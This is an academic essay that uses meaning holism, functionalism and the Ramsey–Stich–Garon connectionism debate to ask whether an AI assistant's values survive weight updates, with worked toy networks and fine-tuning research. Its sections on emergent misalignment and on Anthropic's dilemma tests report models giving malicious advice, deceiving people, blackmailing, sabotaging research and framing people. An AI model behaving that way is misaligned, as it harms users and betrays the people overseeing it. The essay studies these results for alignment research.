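Both supporters and opponents of holism have relied on the step from "some inferences contribute to a word's meaning" to "all of them do". *Meaning Holism* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, defends this step on the ground that Quine was right to reject any distinction between inferences that make up a word's meaning and those that merely reflect facts about the world. Fodor and Lepore, who thought the conclusion was unacceptable, used the step to discredit theories that identify meaning with a role in inference. As *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block, 1993) summarizes their reasoning, they argued that supporters of these theories can't leave out every inference, because then all words would have the same empty meaning, and that without a principled way to choose among the inferences,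 they have to include them all.

In his article on holism, Block calls the step fallacious. A bald man can have some hairs, and there is no principled line between the bald and the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, suppose that one update halves the effect of the assistant's honesty on false sentences, and another changes that effect by a hundredth of a percentage point. The first clearly bears on whether the assistant still values honesty as it did, and the second clearly doesn't, even if we can't say exactly where between them changes start to matter.

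Block adds that the argument is nevertheless "onto something", because a molecularist still has to choose which connections count. The comparison with baldness gives little help here. We can tell which of two men is balder without drawing a line between bald and not bald, because we know that baldness depends on how much hair a man has and where. But there is no agreed way to rank the causes and effects of a mental state from central to incidental. Block reports that even for pain, years of discussion have produced no proposal for a functional property that all pains share and nothing else has. Yen (2017) argues that molecularists do need a principled distinction in kind between the inferences that count and those that don't. If Yen is right, they still have to explain that distinction, though this gap in their view wouldn't make holism true.

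Another way to avoid the conclusion is to accept that every part of the causal profile matters to a value but deny that every change to the profile makes a difference. *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (Jackman 1999) compares meaning to a student's final letter grade, which depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework. If one better quiz raises the student's average from 84.0 to 84.3, the grade may still be a B, because many sets of scores lead to the same grade. If a value depended on the full causal profile in this way, an update could alter the profile without changing the value.

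Premise 2 excludes this possibility because it identifies the role with the full causal profile, so any difference in the profile is a difference in the role. Jackman accepts that functionalists who identify a thought's content with its role may be committed to this kind of instability unless they can say which inferences matter. To use his comparison, they would need something like a marking scheme that describes a coarse-grained role and specifies which differences in the causal profile it ignores.

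### Accepting the conclusion, or rejecting premise 4

A holist can also accept that every update replaces every value. Some holists have accepted the corresponding result about language, that there is no real difference between changing what we mean and changing what we believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard to imagine anyone stopping there. It describes a milder version in which, strictly speaking, nobody ever changes their mind, but loosely speaking people do, because the new belief is similar enough to the old one. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) likewise concedes that holism faces its critics' problems in principle but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

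For a network, this would mean that each update strictly replaces the assistant's honesty with a new value, which developers go on calling "honesty" as long as it is close enough to the old one. They would still need a criterion for how close is close enough, and they might disagree about it without anyone being mistaken. Block reports that Putnam and Stich thought translating one person's words into another's is not an objective process, because it depends on how the translator chooses to weigh different kinds of similarity. Similarly, a regulator who worries about fraud and an engineer who worries about broken software could weigh the effects of honesty differently, and so disagree about whether two checkpoints share it.

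Others would reject premise 4 if it means that the old state no longer exists, since a state can change kind and continue to exist, as a tadpole does when it becomes a frog. If a single state persists through many updates, we can again say that it drifted, meaning that it came to have less effect on false sentences.

This reply doesn't show that the value itself survives. Stich describes Mrs. T, who as a young woman was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. In old age she lost her memory until she no longer knew what an assassination was or what dying was. When Stich asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but almost everyone Stich consulted judged that she no longer believed it. If, as Stich supposes, her illness erased her other memories but left intact the stored sentence behind that answer, then the same state lasted throughout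 but stopped being the belief that McKinley was assassinated. Similarly, a state that began as the assistant's honesty could persist after it was no longer honesty.

Mrs. T's case also counts against premise 2. If her other memories had returned, the sentence would have interacted with them just as before, so its full causal profile had not changed. The standard that is too strict about the word "darn" would therefore count her belief as preserved, even though by common sense she has lost it.

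### Five test cases

Anyone who rejects the argument still has to say which changes a value can survive. Five cases show what a criterion for this must handle. Each begins with an assistant that values honesty.

In the case of the unrelated fact, an update teaches the assistant the postal codes of a city. The update slightly shifts the probabilities of the assistant's words in job references, but the assistant remains just as reluctant to include false claims. Its honesty should therefore count as unchanged. A criterion that counted it as changed would imply that nearly every update changes the assistant's values.

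In the case of new means, the assistant has been writing "no complaints on record" about companies that keep no record of complaints. It stops when it learns that readers take the phrase to mean that nobody has complained. Its behaviour has changed because it has a new belief about what misleads people, but its honesty has the same role in the new choice as in the old one. A criterion that compared only replies would wrongly classify this as a change of value.

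In the slow slide, suppose that the assistant at first leaves out a false claim in 98 per cent of the cases where a user asks for one, and that each update lowers this figure by 0.05 percentage points. Each update makes a negligible difference, but after a thousand of them the figure is 98 − (1,000 × 0.05) = 48 per cent. A criterion for keeping the same value should register that change. But sameness is normally transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A rule that counts the value as the same after each update therefore has to count it as the same at the end. Baldness raises the same problem when a man loses one hair at a time.

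An update can leave the assistant's choices unchanged but alter the internal mechanism that produces them, much as a different attention head took over subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. If the new parts do the same job, the value has kept its role. But a new mechanism can also bring a new motive, such as a desire for good marks from examiners. A criterion for sameness of values has to distinguish these two cases, and the assistant's replies alone may not be enough to do so.

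An assistant works in an office where a green tick beside a claim means that a colleague has checked it, and the assistant repeats only claims with ticks. Its owner then moves it, without changing its weights, to an office where the tick means that someone has saved the file. The assistant responds to ticks exactly as before, but it now passes on many falsehoods. Whether it still has the same value depends on whether a functional role includes only the network's inputs, outputs and what happens between them, or also the things in the world to which they are connected.

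Stich describes a human counterpart. Tom, who lives in the twentieth century, and Dick, a Victorian, each say that someone called "Ike" was a politician who played golf a lot, and everything in their heads about Ike matches. But Tom has heard about Dwight Eisenhower, while Dick has heard about Reginald Angell-James. Most people Stich asked were at first inclined to say that the two men have different beliefs, though some could see why one might call the beliefs the same.

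Premise 2 implies that the assistant loses its original value in all of these cases except that of the moved network, where the profile stays the same because it already covers what the state would do in any surroundings. The full causal profile is therefore too strict, since a good criterion has to count a value as the same after a harmless update, such as the one that teaches the postal codes. A good criterion also has to distinguish real change, including change that builds up in steps too small to notice, and an unbroken causal history can't do this.

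Finally, a good criterion must exclude some cases. Grindrod and colleagues repeat an old warning that any two things are similar in some respect, so calling two meanings similar is uninformative unless the respect is specified. A state that suppresses falsehoods and one that suppresses unwelcome news are alike in that each makes some sentences less likely. If that similarity were enough for sameness, an honest assistant and a flatterer would have the same value.

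## How far a single weight update reaches

Premise 3 is that any update in a densely connected network alters every state's full causal profile. This is a claim about how networks work, so we can test it by calculation and experiment. The test is how much an update computed from particular examples, such as a list of a city's postal codes, changes what the network does with other inputs, such as a request for a job reference.

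### One training step and a different input

Suppose for simplicity that a network's output for an input x is a single number, f(x). The gradient of the output, ∇f(x), is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which f(x) changes as that weight increases, so a weight that doesn't affect f(x) has an entry of zero.

Now let the network take one training step on an example x′. The step changes each weight by −η × (∂L/∂w). The loss L depends on the weights only through the output for x′, so ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises with that output, which we can call e, multiplied by the weight's entry in ∇f(x′). If Δ stands for "the change in", the changes to all the weights are:

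Δw = −η × e × ∇f(x′)

To find the effect on the output for x, we multiply each weight's change by that weight's entry in ∇f(x) and add the products:

Δf(x) ≈ −η × e × (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′))

The dot stands for this term-by-term multiplying and adding. Researchers call the part in brackets the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′). It measures how much the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is zero, the step leaves f(x) almost unchanged. The formula is approximate because it omits effects that involve η², which are tiny when the step is small.

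Suppose a network has two weights, w = (1, 0.5), and its output is f(x) = w · x. Raising a weight by some amount changes the output by that amount times the matching input, so ∇f(x) is x, and the formula is exact here. We train the network on x′ = (1, 0) with a target of 2, a step size η of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error. The output is 1, so e = 1 − 2 = −1. The weights change by 0.1 × (1, 0) and become (1.1, 0.5).

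| Input x | K(x, x′) | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network never trained on (0.6, 0.8), but its output for that input changed six-tenths as much as its output for the training example. The output for (0, 1) did not change. The update still changed the causal profile of the lasting state that produces this output, because a full causal profile includes what would happen under other inputs. The lasting state here is the pair of weights, which would have produced 1.5 for the input (1, 1) before the update and would produce 1.6 after it.

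Updating the first weight can change the second weight's profile, even though the second weight still contributes 0.5 times the second input. This doesn't happen if contributions only add up. But suppose a later unit triggers an action whenever the total exceeds 1.55. Given the input (1, 1), the second weight used to raise the total from 1 to 1.5, which was too low to trigger the action. After the update, it raises the total from 1.1 to 1.6, so it now has an effect it lacked before. Large networks contain many layers of nonlinear units, so an update plausibly alters the profile of nearly every state.

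### How training on one reply affects others

A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the corresponding formula:

Δ log π(y | x) = −η × A(x) × K(x, x′) × G(x′, y′) + terms of order η²

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to token y after text x, and y′ is the token that follows x′ in the training example. G takes the place of e and lists the model's current probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for y′ and 0 for every other token. K is now a table of overlaps with one entry for each pair of tokens. A converts changes in the network's raw scores into changes in the logarithms of the probabilities. Since probabilities must add up to 1, making one token more likely makes others less likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*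 (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies this formula to the first token of a reply to keep the calculation manageable.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to answer "4" for other images of 4s. It also makes the network more likely to mislabel similar-looking 9s as 4s, but has little effect on digits that look different.

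They then fine-tuned six language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of two collections. Each example contained a question, a preferred reply and a less preferred one. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various replies to 500 of the questions. It was not being trained on most of these replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the preferred replies became steadily more probable. Rephrased versions, the less preferred replies and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more probable at first, then less probable. Random strings of words became less probable from the start.

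Ren and Sutherland explain this by two opposing effects. Training on one reply makes overlapping replies more probable, but it also shifts probability from all other replies to the trained one. Preferred replies to other training questions also kept becoming more probable, even when paired with the wrong question. This might explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers with facts that belong to a different question.

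The effects were larger in direct preference optimization, which also used the less preferred replies. Almost every reply the researchers tracked became less probable. Most of the lost probability went to whatever was already most probable under the model, whether or not people preferred it. All these measurements show that training on a few thousand replies affects the probability of text that has almost nothing in common with them. But the measurements cover many updates, so they don't isolate the effect of one.

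### How many weights an update changes

The sum in the kernel runs over all the weights, so an update might reach less far if it changed only a few of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference optimization. Reinforcement learning typically has a network try out answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were the same afterwards, to within 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports a recount that allows for the way computers round weights, with 36 to 92 per cent unchanged after reinforcement learning and typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast remains.

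Mukherjee and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the training text. When they fine-tuned a model on correct answers it wrote itself, about 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Preference optimization on unfamiliar replies left only about 7 per cent unchanged. The update that teaches the assistant postal codes would probably change most of the weights, because it could not have written the correct codes itself.

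Rounding explains much of the apparent stability. Training programs usually keep a precise copy of the weights but run the network on a rounded copy, in a format called BF16 that stores only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared these copies while five models with up to about 7 billion weights learned to solve mathematics problems. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the rounded weights did not change.

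A rounded weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 0.0004. A typical step in these experiments moved a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded weight would change only after roughly a hundred steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise reports that in a model with 30 billion weights, under five kinds of reinforcement learning, the precise update changes many weights but few change after rounding.

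These findings give little reason to exempt values from premise 3. One per cent of 7 billion weights is still 70 million. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changed weights were spread over nearly all the network's weight matrices, so there was no large untouched region where a value could be stored. In the two-weight network, the update changed only one weight, but it altered the output for every input whose first number was not zero.

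### Weight entanglement

An update also reaches further if the weights it changes take part in many different computations. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, use the term "weight entanglement" to mean that a network's different functions depend on overlapping sets of weights, so nobody can reliably find one function and change it alone. They contrast this with an ordinary electric motor, in which a mechanic can replace a worn bearing without changing the speed controller. If every piece of metal contributed to every job, repairing one function would mean retuning or rebuilding the whole motor.

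Chindemi and Grewe blame this condition on the usual training method, which can change every weight that helped produce an output without first establishing which function needs correcting. They accept that shared weights can help a network apply what it learned from one task to another, but they want each function to stay linked to a set of weights that researchers can identify. Researchers could test for such a link by disabling a set of weights and checking that one function suffers while unrelated ones remain largely intact. Chindemi and Grewe also propose a different kind of network, which would choose a few reusable components for each input and update only those. Premise 3 might well be false of such a network, but that would not apply to the densely connected networks in use today.

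In 1990 three philosophers drew the more radical conclusion that because beliefs are stored in shared weights, they have no separate causal roles. Entanglement in Chindemi and Grewe's sense implies only that changing one function may change others, and does not specify how much.

A mechanism can even keep its weights and still lose its role. Chindemi and Grewe cite research in which fine-tuning suppressed some of a model's abilities, and translating the prompts into another language partly restored them. This suggests that the abilities survived but the original prompts no longer triggered them. If further training did this to the assistant's honesty, a researcher who inspected only the weights that oppose false sentences might find nothing wrong.

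### Misconduct that spreads from narrow training

Whether a weight update affects values depends on whether it changes choices, and narrow training sometimes changes choices very widely. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on both the code and the context in which the model wrote it.

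The misconduct spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations. They gave the resulting models 822 prompts and had another model rate how evil each reply was. Before the harmful training, they had also measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get worse replies. The average rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, where −1 would mean that one order exactly reversed the other. For the models without harmful training, it was −0.07.

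A single reply is somewhat harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three kinds of bad advice, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which leaves a model more room to misbehave. This was not true of insecure code, yet the correlation with distance held there too.

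Activation distance and gradient overlap are different measures, but both relate the reach of training to the similarity of two inputs. *Follow the Gradient* compares inputs more directly, using the gradients of the insecure-code examples and those of the harmful replies. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the misconduct as broad but uneven. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways.

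Training on bad advice produced much less misconduct when Li and colleagues presented the same advice as computer code. This is hard to explain if harmful training simply replaces one set of values with another, because the advice was just as bad in both formats.

### When alignment training carries over

Developers who train a model to behave well, by contrast, want the effect to spread. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example replies also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such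 examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. These were much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also had the best overall result in separate audits among the models compared, while training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misconduct in those audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

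A value steers choices across many situations, so the audits are better evidence about values than the test alone. A model that stops blackmailing people in familiar dilemmas but does no better in the audits may have learned only how to behave in such dilemmas. The advice conversations are more likely to have changed a value, but the audits also cover a limited range of situations.

How far training spreads also depends on what the network learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. The kernel allows for this because the gradients in a network with several layers depend on its current weights. Developers therefore can't tell from the training examples alone which values an update will affect. Lindsey (2026), in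 *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' internals, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

### Exceptions to the premise

An update can leave some parts of a network unchanged. Many networks use units that turn every negative sum into zero. If a unit's sum for a training example is −0.3, a slight change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero and an update on that example does not change them. Other networks send each token to a few of many modules, called experts, and an expert that receives no tokens from the current examples gets no update from them. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

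In most such cases, the update still changes what surrounds the unchanged weights. An inactive unit may become active for another input and then receive altered activations from earlier layers. An expert may receive different text because the update changed the part of the network that directs text to experts. An adapter changes the activations that reach the frozen layers after it. A state's full causal profile stays the same only if the update changes nothing that could affect the state or alter its effects.

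Two networks that run side by side and control different machines would meet this condition. The assistant's honesty could hardly meet it, even if a developer stored it in a separate module, because honesty and almost everything else the assistant has learned both influence which sentences it writes. An update elsewhere can change which false sentences the assistant would write if it were not honest, and therefore how much difference its honesty makes.

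Rounding creates a different kind of exception. If an update is too small to change any rounded weight, the network that people use computes exactly what it did before. The more precise copy of the weights has still changed, which could affect later training. Whether that alters a state's profile depends on whether "all possible conditions" include further training.

Premise 3 is close to true for densely connected networks if it is about exact profiles. A typical update changes something about almost every state, whether it teaches the assistant postal codes or makes it dishonest.

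### Why the size of an effect matters

The size of the effects can distinguish such updates. In the two-weight network, the training step changed the output for (0.01, 1) from 0.51 to 0.511, a hundredth of the change at the training example, (1, 0). A comparison of full causal profiles would treat both changes as differences in strength.

We have to measure the total change over many updates as well as the change from each one. If we repeat the same training example, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the output and the target. The output for (1, 0) approaches 2. The output for (0.6, 0.8) approaches 1.6, a total rise of 0.6, although no single step raises it by more than 0.06. The output for (0.01, 1) never rises above 0.52, however long we train. To distinguish gradual drift from harmless variation, we have to compare the latest checkpoint with one from before the training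 began.

We would also have to decide which outputs to compare. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training had a large effect on one test but did not improve the results of separate audits, so a measure based on that test alone would have overstated the change in the model's values. To measure how much a value has changed, we have to cover the range of choices it is supposed to guide.

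## Whether states stored in shared weights have separate roles

We can measure how far an update has changed the assistant's honesty only if honesty has a role of its own. But the assistant's other values may depend on the same weights, and if those weights always work together, perhaps no state in the network is honesty as opposed to kindness. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) drew a similar conclusion about beliefs and thought it extended to desires. Connectionism is the project of modelling the mind with neural networks. Folk psychology is common-sense psychology, and eliminativism is the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, eliminativism is true, but they took no position on whether it is the right model.

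### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology is committed to "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have content, and cause other mental states and behaviour. A state has content if it is about something, as the belief that there is snow in the mountains is about snow. States are functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose one at a time, and if one can cause a thought or action while another plays no part in it. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

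Alice wants to send some e-mails and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. According to folk psychology, her wish to talk to her assistant may be the only one that caused her to go on this occasion, even though her wish to send e-mails would have been enough by itself. The same can happen with beliefs. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying, and may have relied on either belief or both.

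The corresponding question about values arises when a user asks the assistant for a sentence that is false and would hurt a colleague. Honesty and kindness each count against writing it. If values are functionally discrete, there should normally be a fact about which value made the assistant leave the sentence out, and training should be able to remove one value without removing the other.

Many older models of memory store each proposition separately. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the rest, or check which nodes became active during a search.

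### Two networks and seventeen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues built two small networks that store propositions differently. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It classifies 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false. Each proposition is a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, in which the first eight digits encode the animal and the last eight encode the feature. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. The researchers trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

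The network has 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connections, and each helps store information about many propositions. Whenever the network judges a proposition, many connections and hidden units take part. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether, for example, the stored information that cats have fur played a part in a particular judgement.

They trained Network B in the same way, but with a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one extra node. The researchers found that the differences between the two networks' weights were "many and widespread", and that no identifiable group of them was the memory that fish have eggs. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists, but the researchers concluded that these networks have nothing relevant in common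 that we could describe in terms of units and weights. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports general laws, but on this model of memory, those believers would be too varied a group to support such laws.

The comparison is weaker evidence about how a network changes when it learns something new than about how it stores what it has learned. Network B was a separate network, not a later checkpoint of Network A, and two training runs can end with different weights even on identical training examples. The differences therefore don't show how much Network A would have changed if it had then learned one more proposition.

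### The argument in steps

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the reasoning in four steps, which in simpler words are:

1. No identifiable part of the network represents a single proposition.
2. So the representation of a single proposition cannot play a causal role in what the network does.
3. Folk psychology implies that single beliefs do play causal roles in particular inferences and actions.
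4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not prove step 1. A computer may scatter the pieces of a stored sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase only that sentence. Networks might likewise have a hidden code with a separate entry for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics had to show that one was likely.

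Ramsey and colleagues rejected two suggestions about where a network might hold separate beliefs. One was that a belief is the pattern of activations that a proposition produces, which for "Dogs have fur" in Network A is the point (21, 75, 73, 12). But people keep their beliefs while they are not using them, and a network has only one pattern at a time. The other suggestion was that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They replied that such dispositions last long enough but are inseparable from one another, since the same weights underlie them all.

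Egan accepts step 1 for many networks but denies that step 2 follows. A state can have a separate role in one theory even if the parts that realize it have no separate role in a more detailed theory. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular genetics treats as a discrete item with a distinct effect on the body. The complex of chemical structures that realizes the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene causes nothing. Similarly, honesty could be a discrete state in a psychology of the assistant without being a discrete set of weights.

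Step 3 is also a weaker claim than it may seem. Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but doubts that people gain or lose beliefs one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. More importantly, folk psychology includes no account of how beliefs are realized. Children of six or seven explain other people's actions by beliefs and desires without any theory of the underlying mechanism. Egan thinks that refuting folk psychology would take a much stranger discovery than distributed storage, such as that most people are robots that Martians control remotely.

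A value has to steer choices in many situations, and one could demand that a single mechanism do this in all of them. The philosopher Martin Davies made a similar demand about concepts. In his view, common sense implies that anyone with the concept of a bachelor has one internal state that operates in every inference about bachelors. Networks may not work like this. In an example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the activations that represent coffee in a cup bear only a family resemblance to those that represent coffee in a jar. Egan replies that common sense requires an underlying ability but doesn't specify how a thinker exercises it. If Egan is right, honesty could still be one value even if the assistant used somewhat different activations to avoid false claims in job references and in reports on its code.

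Establishing step 4 would not show that beliefs don't exist. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich himself later doubted this inference. A theory can be wrong about many properties of the things it describes, and whether its terms still refer to anything depends on a theory of reference. Stich suspects that our intuitions about reference don't settle this when the theory is badly mistaken. So if common sense turned out to be largely wrong about values, there might be no fact about whether the word "honesty" had ever referred to anything in the assistant.

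### Two values in two shared units

Egan's gene shows that a state can have a separate role without being a separate part at a lower level, but not how this could work in a network. A very small network is enough to show that. Suppose that a signal a is 1 when the assistant registers that the next sentence is false and 0 otherwise, and that a signal b is 1 when it registers that the sentence would hurt someone. Both signals go to both of two hidden units:

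h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b

The network's resistance to writing the sentence is R = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the outgoing weights. The assistant leaves the sentence out if R is above 0.8. An update then changes v₁ from 2 to 0.5 and v₂ from 1 to −0.5.

| What the assistant registers | h₁ | h₂ | R before | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hurtful only (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
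| False and hurtful (a = 1, b = 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Honesty and kindness share the same units and outgoing weights, but they have separate effects. A false sentence raises R by the sum of the outgoing weights, v₁ + v₂, and a hurtful one raises it by their difference, v₁ − v₂. The update changed both weights. It reduced their sum from 3 to 0, so the assistant lost its honesty, but it left their difference at 1, so the assistant's kindness has the same effect as before.

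The example also shows that one stored value can affect the result while the other does not. When the sentence is false but harmless, both hidden units are active and both outgoing weights contribute to the result, but kindness contributes nothing, because b is 0. This contradicts the idea behind step 2, which Forster and Saidel (1994) describe in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. The idea is that if the units and connections that store one representation are active, so is every other representation stored in them. Forster and Saidel offered their own counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though its storage is distributed.

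Ramsey answered that the features of their network with separate effects are not truly distributed, and that its distributed features are not really separate. Someone could say the same about the network with two hidden units. We could rebuild it with one unit for honesty and one for kindness, with outgoing weights of 3 and 1, without ever changing its output. Its storage may therefore be too orderly to count as distributed in Ramsey's sense. But in the original version every hidden unit and outgoing weight serves both values, and this kind of sharing was supposed to rule out separate roles.

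The objection has more force when a network stores more values than it has units. Suppose the assistant also avoids revealing private details, and a third signal, c, goes only to the first unit, so that h₁ = a + b + c. A private detail then raises R by v₁, which is 2 before the update and 0.5 after it. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, the assistant will now reveal private details that are neither false nor hurtful. No other outgoing weights would have prevented this, because v₁ has to be 0.5 if their sum is 0 and their difference is 1. Training could protect privacy only by also changing an incoming weight. Whether a network can lose one value without losing others thus depends on how many values it stores relative to its number of units, and on which weights an update changes.

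### Which of two values acted

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to test whether a belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief. As Stich reports it, the belief was a cause if the person would not have performed the action without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. Their belief that there had been a crash caused the call, because they would not have called without it, but their belief that cats have fur did not, because they would have called anyway.

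Stich objects that the test fails when another belief would have led to the same conclusion. Suppose that Clouseau concludes from his belief about the train that the butler is lying, and never thinks about the hotel. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test then implies that his belief about the train was not a cause, although it was. Stich says such cases are common, because people often have several sets of beliefs or desires that would lead to the same result.

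The assistant could be in the same position. Suppose it considers whether a sentence would hurt someone only if it has found nothing false in it. It then rejects a false and hurtful sentence because it is false, with a = 1 and b = 0. If it had not been honest, it would have registered the hurt, so b and R would both have been 1. It would still have rejected the sentence, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that honesty played no part in the choice.

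We can repair the test for a network, because we can record its activations and rerun it with some of them held fixed. In the recording, b was 0. If we remove honesty's effect and keep b at 0, R falls to 0 and the assistant writes the sentence, so honesty had stopped the assistant from writing it. If a and b had both been 1, both values would have contributed, with honesty adding 3 to the resistance and kindness adding 1.

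This repair answers Stich's objection only if we know which activations carry which signal. We chose the signals in the small network, but nobody chooses them in a large model, so we have to find out whether it has comparable signals. Network A is little help here because it evaluates one proposition at a time and never draws a conclusion from two beliefs that could compete.

### What single neurons do in current models

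Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks in which information is widely distributed and single hidden units have no natural interpretation. For many years, most researchers thought language models were like this, because individual neurons (the hidden units in certain layers) seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, as the assistant with three values and two units does. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break activations down into more interpretable features.

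Several studies from 2026 suggest that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work indicated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, splits each neuron into its positive and negative activations and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

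The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation researchers include. Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis. In one example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as a single job that grew new branches, but someone with a stricter standard might count two or three. Functionalists face a similar choice about how much detail to include in a role.

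Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still take part in unrelated tasks at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the model answers a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel.

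The two facts about John share a neuron, as the two values in the small network share units. But the fact that this neuron is active when someone asks about the Gospel is no reason to think that the stored fact about password-cracking helps produce the answer. Switching the neuron off might weaken both answers. To remove one fact alone, we would have to change something that the other does not depend on, such as the connections that activate the neuron in response to questions about software.

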